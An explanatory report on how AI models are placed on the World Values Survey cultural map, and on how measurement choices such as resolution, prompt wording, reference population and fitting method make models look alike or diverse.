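# How the resolution of a measurement decides whether AI models look homogeneous or diverse

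## What does it mean to say that AI models are alike or different?

AI models are homogeneous to the degree that different models, often from competing companies, respond alike to the same input. Researchers look for homogeneity in models' answers to survey questions about values, and in the stories, metaphors and essays that models write. Some researchers conclude that today's models share a single outlook, while others conclude that models differ widely. Sometimes two readers draw opposite conclusions from the same chart.

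In late June 2026, The Economist put questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's morals and beliefs, to 25 AI models and plotted the models on a map beside the countries of the world. The headline said that AI models' values are very different from most people's, which treats the models as one group and contrasts them with most of humanity. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post with long extracts from the article, interprets the chart the same way. It describes most of the models as being in one corner, more secular and keener on personal freedom than the countries that share the corner with them. The one exception it names is Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

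The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *AI Worldviews*, looked at the same dots and wrote that "the models are far apart". He found that GPT-4o, trained in San Francisco, and DeepSeek R1, trained in Hangzhou, were nearly identical. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, both from the same laboratory, lay at opposite ends of the vertical axis.

Both readings describe the dots on the map correctly. The Economist's headline is about the distance from models to people, while Tunguz's remark is about the distance from one model to another. Tunguz also notes that most of the models fall in the same half of the map, and the headline is consistent with differences among them. But the two readings lead to quite different practical advice. Tunguz suggests that companies buying an AI model for marketing or customer support should compare worldviews as they now compare prices. That makes sense only if the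 models differ by enough to matter to a buyer. If they all sit in roughly one place, a company whose customers hold other values gains little by changing supplier.

### Giving a survey to a language model

The models in this report are language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. A language model answers a question one fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible fragment and then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers each time. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At zero, the model takes the most likely fragment at every step.

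A language model picks up values from the text it is trained on. Talkie, for example, was trained only on text from before 1931. According to The Economist, its answers rate God as extremely important and describe the model as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". Developers then train their models further, often by having people choose the replies they prefer from several candidates, so that the model learns to produce more like them. Anthropic also trains its model Claude on a written list of principles.

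Researchers survey a model by sending it a question with answer options and recording the option it picks. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 questions to Claude Sonnet 4, five times each. He told the model that it was completing a survey about social values, asked it to "select the option that best represents your view", and told it not to explain its answers. Of the 275 replies, 233 were usable answers and 41 were refusals. When he sent the questions without these instructions, the share of refusals rose from 15% to 44%. On the 33 questions that Claude answered under both conditions, however, its answers correlated at 0.98, so the instructions mostly affected whether Claude answered and had little effect on which options it chose.

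Pourdavood asked one program the same thing repeatedly, which is less like an opinion poll than it seems, because a pollster asks many people once and averages their answers. Five answers from Claude show how consistent Claude is, while answers from five Germans show something about how Germans differ.

### The survey and its map

The World Values Survey began in 1981 and has since covered almost 120 societies. Interviewers ask a representative sample in each country a standard set of questions about religion, family, work, politics, trust, tolerance and happiness. Most current comparisons with AI use the seventh wave of data, from 2017 to 2022. The European Values Study, the survey's European sister project, reports in its notice *new dataset versions* that the two projects together had more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions in those years. An eighth wave started in January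 2024 and should run through 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page. A model from 2026 is therefore usually compared with people who answered several years earlier.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed part of this material into a cultural map, which places each country at a point computed from answers to ten questions. The vertical axis, or secular axis, runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes it as a measure of how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The horizontal axis, or self-expression axis, runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right. *WVS Cultural Map* describes this axis as people's freedom from obligations to kin when they plan their lives, while The Economist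 described it as contrasting economic security and safety with personal freedom.

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the answers that mark each pole. A person near the survival end puts security first, is not very happy, would not sign a petition, is wary of trusting others and thinks homosexuality is never justifiable. A person near the traditional end says that God is very important in life, wants children to learn obedience and faith before independence, and thinks abortion is never justifiable. Opposite answers move a respondent to the right or upward. A model that reports being very happy therefore moves towards self-expression, whether or not such a report means anything when it comes from a language model.

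### Three models and one question

A hypothetical example shows how the same answers can make models look alike or different. Three models answer the survey's question on whether homosexuality is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Their answers are 8, 9 and 10.

The models look similar when set beside countries. Pourdavood compared Claude with 90 countries, whose average answers to this survey question run from 1.12 to 9.02, a range of 7.9 points. The three models span 2 points, about a quarter of that range, and all of them lie near the top of it or above it.

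If someone leaves out the countries and draws the axis from 8 to 10, the first model lands on one edge of the chart, the third on the other, and the second exactly halfway between them. The models' answers haven't changed, but a reader would now call the models as different as they could be.

The reference population changed, meaning the people, countries or models against which someone judges a difference large or small. The choice matters even among human reference populations. National averages vary much less than individual answers do, because averaging removes the disagreements within each country. The third model's answer of 10 is above every national average in Pourdavood's data. But a country could average 9.02 on this scale only if some of its people answered 10, so the model is outside the range of national averages and within the range of individual answers.

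Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) illustrate the same effect across the whole map in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*. They had a model invent 93,312 people, one for every combination of levels on ten cultural variables, and then answer the survey as each of them. The invented people spread over a far larger region than the countries, which cluster around the centre. Some of that spread comes from including every combination, however rare it may be in real life, so the result doesn't measure how far real people spread.

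So far the example has treated each answer as exact, but a model's answer might typically vary by 1.5 points when someone asks again. The between-model spread is how far different models' average answers lie from one another. If the true averages were 8, 9 and 10, their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, would be 1 point. The within-model spread is how much one model's answers vary when a researcher repeats or rewords the question. In this example it would be 1.5 points, which is larger than the between-model spread.

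A single answer from each model then cannot reliably rank them. Suppose two models' true averages are one point apart, and each model's answers scatter around its average with a standard deviation of 1.5. The difference between one answer from each has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, which is about twice the gap between the averages. If the scatter follows a bell curve (ignoring that real answers are whole numbers and stop at 10), the model with the lower average scores higher in nearly a third of such comparisons. Averaging twenty answers from each model reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.5 points, and the order is then wrong less than once in fifty times.

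Real models vary this much on some questions and not at all on others. Asked five times whether divorce is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4 gave Pourdavood 10, 7, 7, 7 and 10, a standard deviation of 1.64. But it gave the same answer every time on 40 of the 47 items for which he had more than one usable answer. Rewording a prompt can change the answer more than repeating it does. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) reports that 25 of 29 variations in the tone and phrasing of the instructions before the homosexuality item changed the answer of a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Asking twenty times with one phrasing gives a precise figure for that phrasing only, and another phrasing might give a different figure that is just as precise.

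The answer options also limit which differences the survey can detect. Its question on trust has only two options, so any two models that pick the same one look identical on it. Differences can also be hidden at the end of a scale. In Nguyen and Ahmad's data, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini all answered 10, the top of the scale, on homosexuality every time. These four models may agree exactly, or a longer scale might have separated them.

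These cases all involve resolution, the smallest difference that a measurement can show. It depends on the answer options, the noise and the scale of comparison. With coarse resolution, different models look the same. Fine resolution can make similar models look different if the noise is large, because a chart with a narrow axis displays random sampling variation as if it were a difference in outlook.

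The word "alike" therefore needs a point of comparison, as "near" does. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to a well-known claim that models write alike. It argues that "homogeneity is a comparative property" and that a similarity score means little until we know what score to expect if the models were not unusually similar. In survey answers, likewise, three models at 8, 9 and 10 are homogeneous compared with the world's countries, but a single round of answers can't show whether they differ from each other by more than noise.

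### Two meanings of homogenization

"Homogenization" can mean that models resemble one another or that using them makes people more alike. Much of the public worry is about the second. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence for this effect on users and warn that language models risk standardizing how people write and reason. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) also applies the word to users, whose essays become more similar in their themes, examples or phrasing.

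AI models can be alike without making the people who use them alike. People might also converge on one model's habits if everyone used it, even if other models were very different. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) studies this with a mathematical model of authors who adapt to an AI's style while the AI adapts to theirs. A shared AI can leave very little variety in language, but authors' own preferences, and versions of the AI fitted to each author, can preserve it. This result shows what could happen and isn't based on measurements of actual writers.

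Resolution also affects whether what people produce with AI looks homogeneous. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) compared code that contestants had submitted to competitions on the website Kaggle. Entries to the same contest had become more alike on a measure that compares short strings of code, but he found no evidence of convergence on one that captures a program's approach and intent. He concludes that AI tools are making contestants express their solutions in similar ways while their strategies stay as varied as before.

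The dispute over the cultural map is only about models, but it matters to people who worry that users will become more alike. If models differed enough, a population could stay diverse by having its members use different ones. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave creativity tests to people and to a broad set of models, and found that the models' responses were much more alike than the people's. They warned that users may therefore drift towards the same limited set of ideas whichever model they choose.

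## How is a model placed on the World Values Survey's cultural map?

A model's position on the cultural map consists of two numbers calculated from its answers to ten survey questions. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, developed a procedure for calculating them and applied it to five of OpenAI's GPT models. They rebuilt the map from the survey data, then applied the same calculation to the models' answers as to people's. Greco and colleagues adopted this procedure. Nguyen and Ahmad did too, but they changed one step in a way that can affect how far a model lands from the center of the map.

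### The ten questions

The surveys contain several hundred variables, and dozens of them relate to each axis, according to the University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data*. The map uses five for each axis. The last column below gives each item's loading, which is how strongly people's answers to the item correlate with their position on the axis. The loadings come from the survey association's documentation, as reproduced in Johnson's *Measuring the Machine* (2026).

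| Item | Answer options | Axis | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy) | self-expression | 0.59 |
| Trust | most people can be trusted, or you need to be very careful | self-expression | 0.44 |
| Signing a petition | have done, might do, would never do | self-expression | 0.54 |
| Homosexuality | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always) | self-expression | 0.58 |
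| Post-materialism | the two most important of four national goals | self-expression | 0.59 |
| Importance of God | 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important) | secular | 0.70 |
| Abortion | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always) | secular | 0.61 |
| National pride | 1 (very proud) to 4 (not at all proud) | secular | 0.60 |
| More respect for authority | good thing, don't mind, bad thing | secular | 0.51 |
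| Autonomy | up to five of eleven qualities for children to learn | secular | 0.61 |

Two of the items are indices. For the post-materialism index, a respondent chooses the country's most important and second most important goals. Maintaining order and fighting rising prices are materialist choices, while giving people more say and protecting free speech are post-materialist. Two materialist choices score 1, one of each scores 2, and two post-materialist choices score 3.

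The autonomy index counts only four of the eleven qualities respondents can choose from, as the Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* explains. Choosing obedience or religious faith moves the score towards the traditional end, and choosing independence or determination moves it the other way. The index runs from −2 to 2, and someone who picks hard work, thrift, imagination, tolerance and good manners scores 0.

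Only three of the ten items have a ten-point scale. The other seven offer between two and five positions, which limits how finely the map can separate respondents.

### From answers to coordinates

Tao and colleagues used surveys from 2005 to 2022, with 393,536 respondents in 112 countries and territories. They first standardized the answers to each question by subtracting the average answer and dividing by the standard deviation. A standardized answer measures how unusual the answer is among all respondents. Without this step, the ten-point questions would outweigh the question on trust, which has only two options.

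The next step is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many correlated variables with a few weighted sums. The first sum is the weighted combination of the ten standardized answers that varies most across respondents. The second is uncorrelated with the first and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. In this dataset, the two sums together keep 39% of the variation in people's answers, so two respondents at the same point on the map can still have given quite different answers.

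Most items contribute to both sums, which makes the sums hard to interpret. Tao and colleagues therefore applied a varimax rotation, which turns the two axes together until each item has, as far as possible, a large loading on one axis and a small one on the other. The rotation doesn't change the respondents' positions relative to one another.

The last step converts the rotated scores, PC1 and PC2, into the coordinates of the published map. The survey association supplies the formulas:

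x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

The average respondent scores zero on both components, which puts them at (0.38, −0.01) on the map. One component unit is about 12% longer horizontally than vertically because the two multipliers differ.

Reversing the formula converts a map coordinate back into component units. Nguyen and Ahmad take (3.35, 0.50) as the position that Tao and colleagues found for GPT. Subtracting 0.38 from the first coordinate and dividing by 1.81 gives 1.64. If component scores have a standard deviation of 1 across survey respondents, as is usual, GPT was 1.64 standard deviations more self-expressive than the average one.

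Tao and colleagues placed each country by averaging its respondents' coordinates within each year's survey and then averaging across the years. A country's dot is an average of many people, while a model is scored as if it were one respondent. On trust, for example, a country can take any value between 0 and 1, depending on how many of its people trust others, but a model that answers once can only be at 0 or 1.

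### Putting the questions to a model

Tao and colleagues began each prompt with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." They then gave the question, the answer options and an instruction to reply with only a number or a listed option and to give no reasons. They adjusted these formatting instructions for each question until the models reliably followed them.

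The researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, so they asked each question only once per wording. They used ten wordings, which differed in the opening sentence. Some replaced "average" with "typical" or dropped it, some replaced "human being" with "person" or "individual", and the tenth addressed the model as "a world citizen". Ten questions in ten wordings gave a hundred answers and ten pairs of coordinates per model, and the model's dot on the map is the mean of those pairs. The researchers tested GPT-3 with only one wording because OpenAI withdrew it before they could test the others.

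The calculation uses only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so averaging the ten coordinates gives the same point as averaging the ten answers first. If two of a model's answers are that people can be trusted and the other eight recommend care, its trust score is 0.2. A country where a fifth of people trust others would have the same score, but the model's score comes from its answers to ten wordings of one sentence.

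The opening sentence also makes it unclear whose values the answers describe. A model that followed the instruction and accurately reproduced how people around the world answer would land near the average respondent at (0.38, −0.01). A model that lands far from there might be wrong about the average person or might be giving its own views, and the coordinates don't show which. Pourdavood, by contrast, asked Claude for its own view.

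Some of the questions also fit models poorly. In the original survey, interviewers fill in the respondent's nationality when they ask about national pride, but Tao and colleagues asked "How proud are you to be your nationality?" without naming one. They also asked each model whether it had ever signed a petition.

At Google in 2022, Johnson measured the probability that the company's language model PaLM assigned to each answer option. This gave a spread of answers like that of a country's respondents, rather than the single answer one respondent would give. She averaged over 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question and corrected for PaLM's bias toward positive phrases such as "very important". These changes moved the larger version of PaLM about half a map unit from its position under a single prompt.

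Her method had its own drawbacks. PaLM did not give sensible probabilities across ten options, so she merged each ten-point scale into two categories. She also found that removing an unpopular option changed how the model divided its probability among the rest. In her example, dropping "not at all important" from a question about family lowers "very important" from 84% to 75%. Her question on national priorities replaced the usual four goals with others, including a stable economy and the fight against crime. PaLM's and GPT's positions therefore come from somewhat different questionnaires, even though the maps have the same name.

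### A worked example

Suppose a model gives the ten answers in the table below. The loadings are published, but the averages and standard deviations are round numbers chosen for illustration. A positive standardized score points towards self-expression in the first five rows and towards secular values in the last five.

| Item | Answer | Average | Standard deviation | Standardized | Times loading |
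|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 2 (quite happy) | 1.9 | 0.7 | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Trust | 1 (can be trusted) | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Petition | 2 (might do) | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Homosexuality | 10 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 1.82 | 1.05 |
| Post-materialism | 2 (mixed) | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Importance of God | 5 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Abortion | 7 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
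| National pride | 2 (quite proud) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Respect for authority | 2 (don't mind) | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Autonomy | −1 (independence only) | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

The last column adds up to 2.14 for the first five items and 2.08 for the other five. Dividing each total by the sum of its five squared loadings (1.52 for the self-expression axis and 1.85 for the secular axis) gives component scores of 1.41 and 1.12. This version leaves out the small weight that the full calculation gives each item on the other axis. Rescaling the scores gives x = 1.81 × 1.41 + 0.38 = 2.93 and y = 1.61 × 1.12 − 0.01 = 1.79.

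The map is coarse enough that changing one answer can move a model a long way. If the model rates homosexuality 9 instead of 10, it moves about 0.2 units to the left. If it says that you need to be very careful in dealing with people, instead of that most people can be trusted, it moves 1.2 units, because the trust question has only two options. Tao and colleagues found GPT-4o 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, so those two countries are at most 0.41 units apart. Two models that differ on trust but agree on the other nine questions would be about three times that far apart.

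Averaging over wordings makes such jumps smaller only if the wordings produce different answers. A model that gives the same answer to the trust question in all ten wordings still moves the full distance.

### Fitting the axes to people or to countries

Tao and colleagues fitted the PCA to individual respondents, as did Greco and colleagues. Nguyen and Ahmad instead averaged the answers within each country, standardized the averages and fitted the PCA to 88 countries. They then applied the same rescaling formulas. They don't mention a rotation in their description of the method.

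Researchers can reasonably map either countries or individual respondents. The University of the Philippines' *Researchers develop a method for creating maps that show how national cultures have evolved* describes a project that produces two maps from each wave of the survey, one of countries and one of individual respondents. The project treats these as separate maps, whereas Nguyen and Ahmad's formulas put a fit to countries on the scale of a fit to individuals.

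The two methods differ because they take their constants (the averages, standard deviations and weights) from different populations. The order of averaging makes no difference by itself, since with complete answers and the same constants, averaging the coordinates of a country's respondents gives the same point as computing coordinates from their average answers.

Country averages have smaller standard deviations than individual answers. As an illustration that comes from neither paper, suppose that answers on homosexuality have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 3.3 among individuals and 2.2 among country averages. These standard deviations are again assumed round figures, though the range of country averages in Pourdavood's data is compatible with the second. An answer of 10 would have a standardized score of 6/3.3 = 1.82 in a fit to individuals and 6/2.2 = 2.73 in a fit to countries,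 so it would look one and a half times as extreme in the fit to countries.

But the countries' scores grow by the same factor. The score of the country with the highest average in Pourdavood's data (9.02) rises from 1.52 to 2.28, so the model doesn't overtake it or fall behind it on this item. The larger scores are misleading only if someone compares a coordinate from one fit with a map from the other.

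The next step can also undo much of the stretch. Averaging people's answers by country strengthens the correlations between items, because individual quirks cancel out. Johnson quotes Inglehart's finding that the two dimensions explain 71% of the variation among societies, whereas Tao and colleagues found that they explain 39% among individuals. Stronger correlations mean larger loadings, and if each item belonged to one axis only, a share of 71% would imply a typical loading of 0.84, the square root of 0.71. Dividing by the sum of squared loadings then shrinks the result more than it does in the fit to individuals. On these figures, an answer of 10 on homosexuality adds nearly as much to a model's score in the fit to countries (0.65 component units) as in the fit to individuals (0.69).

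On the trust question, by contrast, people within a country disagree, while most national averages are fairly close together. If a quarter of all respondents trust others, the standard deviation among individuals is 0.43. Suppose that it is 0.15 among countries. Fitting to countries instead of individuals then raises a trusting model's standardized score from 1.74 to 5.0 and the score's contribution from 0.51 to 1.18 component units. Fitting to countries can therefore push a model outwards mainly through the questions on which people differ much more than countries do.

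All this assumes that the software scales the component scores to a standard deviation of 1. Some PCA programs don't, and then the larger standardized scores carry over to the map almost in full. Nguyen and Ahmad don't report which kind of program they used.

The fit to countries could help explain why some of Nguyen and Ahmad's models lie beyond the edge of the published map. They place GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, at x = 6.05. With the figures from the worked example, a respondent who gave the most self-expressive answer to all five questions would reach only about x = 5.9. GPT-4o-mini's answers were slightly less self-expressive than that, because its answer on petitions varied even when they repeated the same prompt. Its position therefore suggests that the fit to countries lengthened the axis, although the assumed averages and the omitted weights could account for a gap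 this small.

Two small versions of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, are at y = 3.77 and y = 3.96, above the top of Nguyen and Ahmad's chart. Both positions are possible under either fit, because in the worked example a single respondent with extreme answers could reach about y = 5.4.

Other evidence counts against a large stretch of the map. Nguyen and Ahmad place GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18), only 0.45 units from the position they take from Tao and colleagues. If the whole map had grown by half, GPT-4o should have landed much further to the right. But the comparison is weak, because Nguyen and Ahmad describe the earlier position once as the average of the GPT models and once as GPT-4o's own. They also used a later version of the model and a different temperature. They plan to release their data and code. Refitting the axes to individual respondents, while keeping the model answers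 the same, would show how much of GPT-4o-mini's 6.05 comes from the method.

### When a model won't answer

A position on the map requires answers to all ten questions. Five of the 112 countries in Tao and colleagues' data (Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan) are missing from the map because each has no valid responses to at least one question. Nguyen and Ahmad applied a stricter requirement for complete data, which left them with 88 countries, and they attribute most of the difference to gaps in the European data. The countries that appear around a model therefore depend partly on which questions interviewers could ask in each country.

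When a model refused to answer a question, Tao and colleagues recorded a missing value and removed the set of ten answers that contained it, then calculated the model's position from the remaining wordings. Only GPT-3.5-turbo refused, and only when they asked it to answer as a person from a particular country. They lost a whole position only once, when the model answered as a Libyan and refused the same question under all ten wordings. They name homosexuality as that question, but they report only two refusals on homosexuality and thirty on abortion, so abortion seems more likely.

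Refusal mattered much more in Nguyen and Ahmad's study, where two of the twelve models have no position on the map. Meta's Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all thirty wordings. AceGPT-7B, which had additional training on Arabic text, never gave a usable answer on national pride. The map therefore shows only the other ten models and cannot display how these two differed from them.

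AceGPT-7B would also have been the best test of a common explanation of the results, that models take their values from their training text. If they do, training on Arabic text should move a model towards Arab countries. Nguyen and Ahmad filled in (imputed) the model's missing answer on national pride, which placed it at about (0.5, 1.5), near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe and far from any in the Middle East or North Africa. They present this result as an illustration and don't endorse the method.

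AceGPT-7B's position is less certain than a single imputed answer would suggest, because the model also gave few usable answers to other questions: of thirty attempts, four succeeded on the importance of God, six on happiness and nine on abortion. The imputed value is also ambiguous, because Nguyen and Ahmad describe it both as zero and as the midpoint of the scale. After standardization, zero is the average answer, which tends to express more pride in nationality than the midpoint of 2.5. With the averages from the worked example, using the midpoint instead of the average would move a model up by about 0.6 units.

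Filling in the average for refused questions also makes a model look more moderate. If the model in the worked example refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, as Llama3.1-8B did, filling in the average for both would move it towards the centre of the map, from (2.93, 1.79) to (1.67, 1.26), even though a refusal isn't evidence that its values are average. Several models that refused the same questions would all get the average on those items, so they could look more alike than they do on the questions they answered.

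Researchers can also reword a question until the model answers. When AceGPT-7B did not answer the question about God, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead. The new wording made this item the least reliable of the ten across the models, and they returned to the original wording.

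## Do the map studies show one cluster or many positions?

Two early, often-cited studies tested only OpenAI's models, so they could show which people GPT resembles but not whether other companies' models resemble the same people.

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave GPT the World Values Survey and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They compared these with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations, using 262 variables instead of the map's ten items. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and then to a group that includes Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. For each nation, they also calculated how well GPT's answers correlated with the average answers of its people. The more a nation's culture differed from that of the United States, the weaker this correlation was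 (r = −0.70 across 49 nations). They concluded that GPT resembles people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.

GPT's resemblance to a nation's people correlated even more strongly, at 0.85, with the nation's Human Development Index. GPT may therefore resemble people in rich countries generally more than Americans specifically. In a PCA of all the variables, GPT was also an outlier on the third and fourth components. A two-axis map can't show this, so a model could appear next to the United States on the map and still give answers unlike those of any country.

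### Five versions of GPT

Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, on the cultural map. All five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and its average distance from the 107 countries and territories on the map was 2.42.

Measured by its average distance to these countries, GPT-4o is about as unusual as Finland. The two are only 0.20 units apart, so Finland's own average must be between about 2.2 and 2.6.

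The study by Tao and colleagues supports both answers, depending on the axis. They call the models' lean towards self-expression "remarkably consistent" but report more variation on the secular axis. They describe GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o as more secular, GPT-4-turbo as more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 as close to the global average.

The models' distances from countries limit how far apart the models can be. GPT-3.5-turbo was 5.14 units from Jordan and GPT-4o was 4.10, so the two are at least 1.04 units apart. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo were 0.45 and 0.28 units from Switzerland, so they are at most 0.73 units apart, less than a fifth of the distance from GPT-4o to Jordan. The paper still describes one as more secular and the other as more traditional.

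The paper's comparison of average distances is weaker evidence of similarity, because two models can be equally far from most countries and still lie on different sides of them. The five averages run from 2.39 to 3.35, and Tao and colleagues describe the distributions of distances as similar.

The study then tested cultural prompting, which tells a model to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance between the model's answers and the country's own position from 2.42 to 1.57. Across the five models, it brought the answers closer for 71% to 81% of countries. GPT-4o's distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance to Finland rose from 0.20 without the prompt to 2.43 with it.

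The one-sentence instruction to answer as a Jordanian must have moved GPT-4o by at least 3.74 units on the map, more than five times the largest possible gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo under the ordinary prompts. A model's dot on the map shows how it answers by default.

### The Economist's 25 models

The Economist's map, titled "Godless hippies", covers many more companies than Tao and colleagues' study. According to the blog Why Evolution Is True, Grok favors personal freedom as much as the other models do but is more traditional than nearly all countries. *Measuring the social, ethical, and political values of different AI models*, a post about the map on the blog Condensed concepts, describes the models as distant from almost everyone, with only a few models close to the English-speaking world.

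Tunguz, who called the models far apart, also published the chart with alt text that describes the dots as "clustered" in the secular, self-expressive corner. None of these three accounts gives the models' coordinates, so readers can't use them to calculate whether the models lie closer together than countries do.

Tunguz supports his view with pairs of models. Besides GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models, he points to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash, which are neighbors at the far self-expressive end. His examples show that models from one laboratory can differ and models from rival countries can agree. But 25 models form 300 pairs, and someone looking for striking pairs would probably find a few even if a model's origin had some influence on its position. A fairer test would compare the average distance between models from the same laboratory with the average distance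 between models from different laboratories.

### Ten models with coordinates

Nguyen and Ahmad published coordinates for the ten models they could place. The table lists the models from most to least self-expressive. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values it learns in training.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | x (self-expression) | y (secular) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
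| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI, US | undisclosed | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI, US | undisclosed | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral AI, France | 7 billion | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba, China | 7 billion | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | 01.AI, China | 6 billion | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Phi3-Mini | Microsoft, US | 3.8 billion | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Alibaba, China | 1.5 billion | 2.72 | 3.77 |
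| Qwen2.5-3B | Alibaba, China | 3 billion | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic, US | undisclosed | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | Google, US | 2 billion | 0.88 | 2.11 |

All ten models are in the self-expression half of the map, to the right of the average country (x = 0.38). On the secular axis they are split, with six above zero and four below.

Nguyen and Ahmad point out that the average of the ten models, (2.97, 0.59), is only 0.39 units from the GPT position they take from Tao and colleagues, (3.35, 0.50). But only two of the models, Yi-6B and GPT-4o, are within one unit of that position. The average also depends heavily on the two small Qwen models, which are so secular that they lie above the top of the chart. Without them, the average y falls from 0.59 to −0.22, which moves the group from slightly secular to slightly traditional.

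The standard deviations of the ten positions are about 1.5 units horizontally and 2.1 vertically. Without the two small Qwen models, they are about 1.6 and 1.3. Nguyen and Ahmad don't report the same figures for their 88 countries, but the rescaling formulas give them if the component scores have a standard deviation of 1 across countries. The formulas multiply those scores by 1.81 and 1.61, so the countries' standard deviations would be 1.81 units horizontally and 1.61 vertically.

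On that assumption, the models are spread out about as widely as the countries. The typical distance (the root mean square over all pairs) is 3.6 units between two models, or 2.9 without the two small Qwen models, and 3.4 between two countries. If the component scores vary more than assumed, the countries are further apart and the models look more alike by comparison. There is some reason to doubt that the countries' vertical spread is much larger than assumed, because the chart stops at y = 2.6 and Nguyen and Ahmad mark only the two Qwen models as lying above that line. If the vertical standard deviation were 3 units, about a fifth of the countries should lie above it too.

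These figures come from an unusual selection of models. Seven of the ten have 7 billion parameters or fewer, and GPT-4o first appeared in May 2024, two years before Nguyen and Ahmad tested it. The three smallest models with a published size, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, are also the three most secular. A study of larger models might find much less variation on the secular axis.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini are near opposite ends of the horizontal range, so the spread doesn't come from the small models. But it depends on very few models. Without GPT-4o-mini and the two small Qwen models, the horizontal standard deviation falls to 1.2, and GPT-4o-mini's extreme position may be partly due to how Nguyen and Ahmad fitted the axes. Some of the gaps between models may also be measurement error, because changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units.

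*Prompt and Prejudice* (Rajesh, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, reached a different result with eight models and eight countries. By default, the models occupied a much narrower region of the map than the countries did. The choice of countries could explain part of the difference in results. Eight countries from different corners of the map are further apart, on average, than a larger set that also includes many similar countries, so any group of models looks more compact beside them. The choice of models also affects the comparison, as the small Qwen models show.

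Models that researchers describe as Western can fall in different Western parts of the map. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma-4-31B to answer as a typical human. It landed in the Catholic European zone, whereas Tao and colleagues' models were closest to Protestant Europe and the English-speaking countries. Abels and colleagues mapped only this one model, so we can't tell where others would land with the same prompt.

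Gemma's position may reflect a mistaken idea of the typical human rather than values of its own. Atari and colleagues found a similar mistake when they asked GPT to list ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". GPT mostly gave personal characteristics, as people in WEIRD societies do. People elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles.

### Does a model's country of origin predict its position?

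In Nguyen and Ahmad's coordinates, the models do not divide by country of origin on the self-expression axis. If models took on the values of the country that made them, Chinese models should be near China and American models near the United States. The four Chinese models have an average x of 2.80, and the six American and European models average 3.09. Yi-6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, is only 0.08 units from the position that Nguyen and Ahmad take from Tao and colleagues for GPT.

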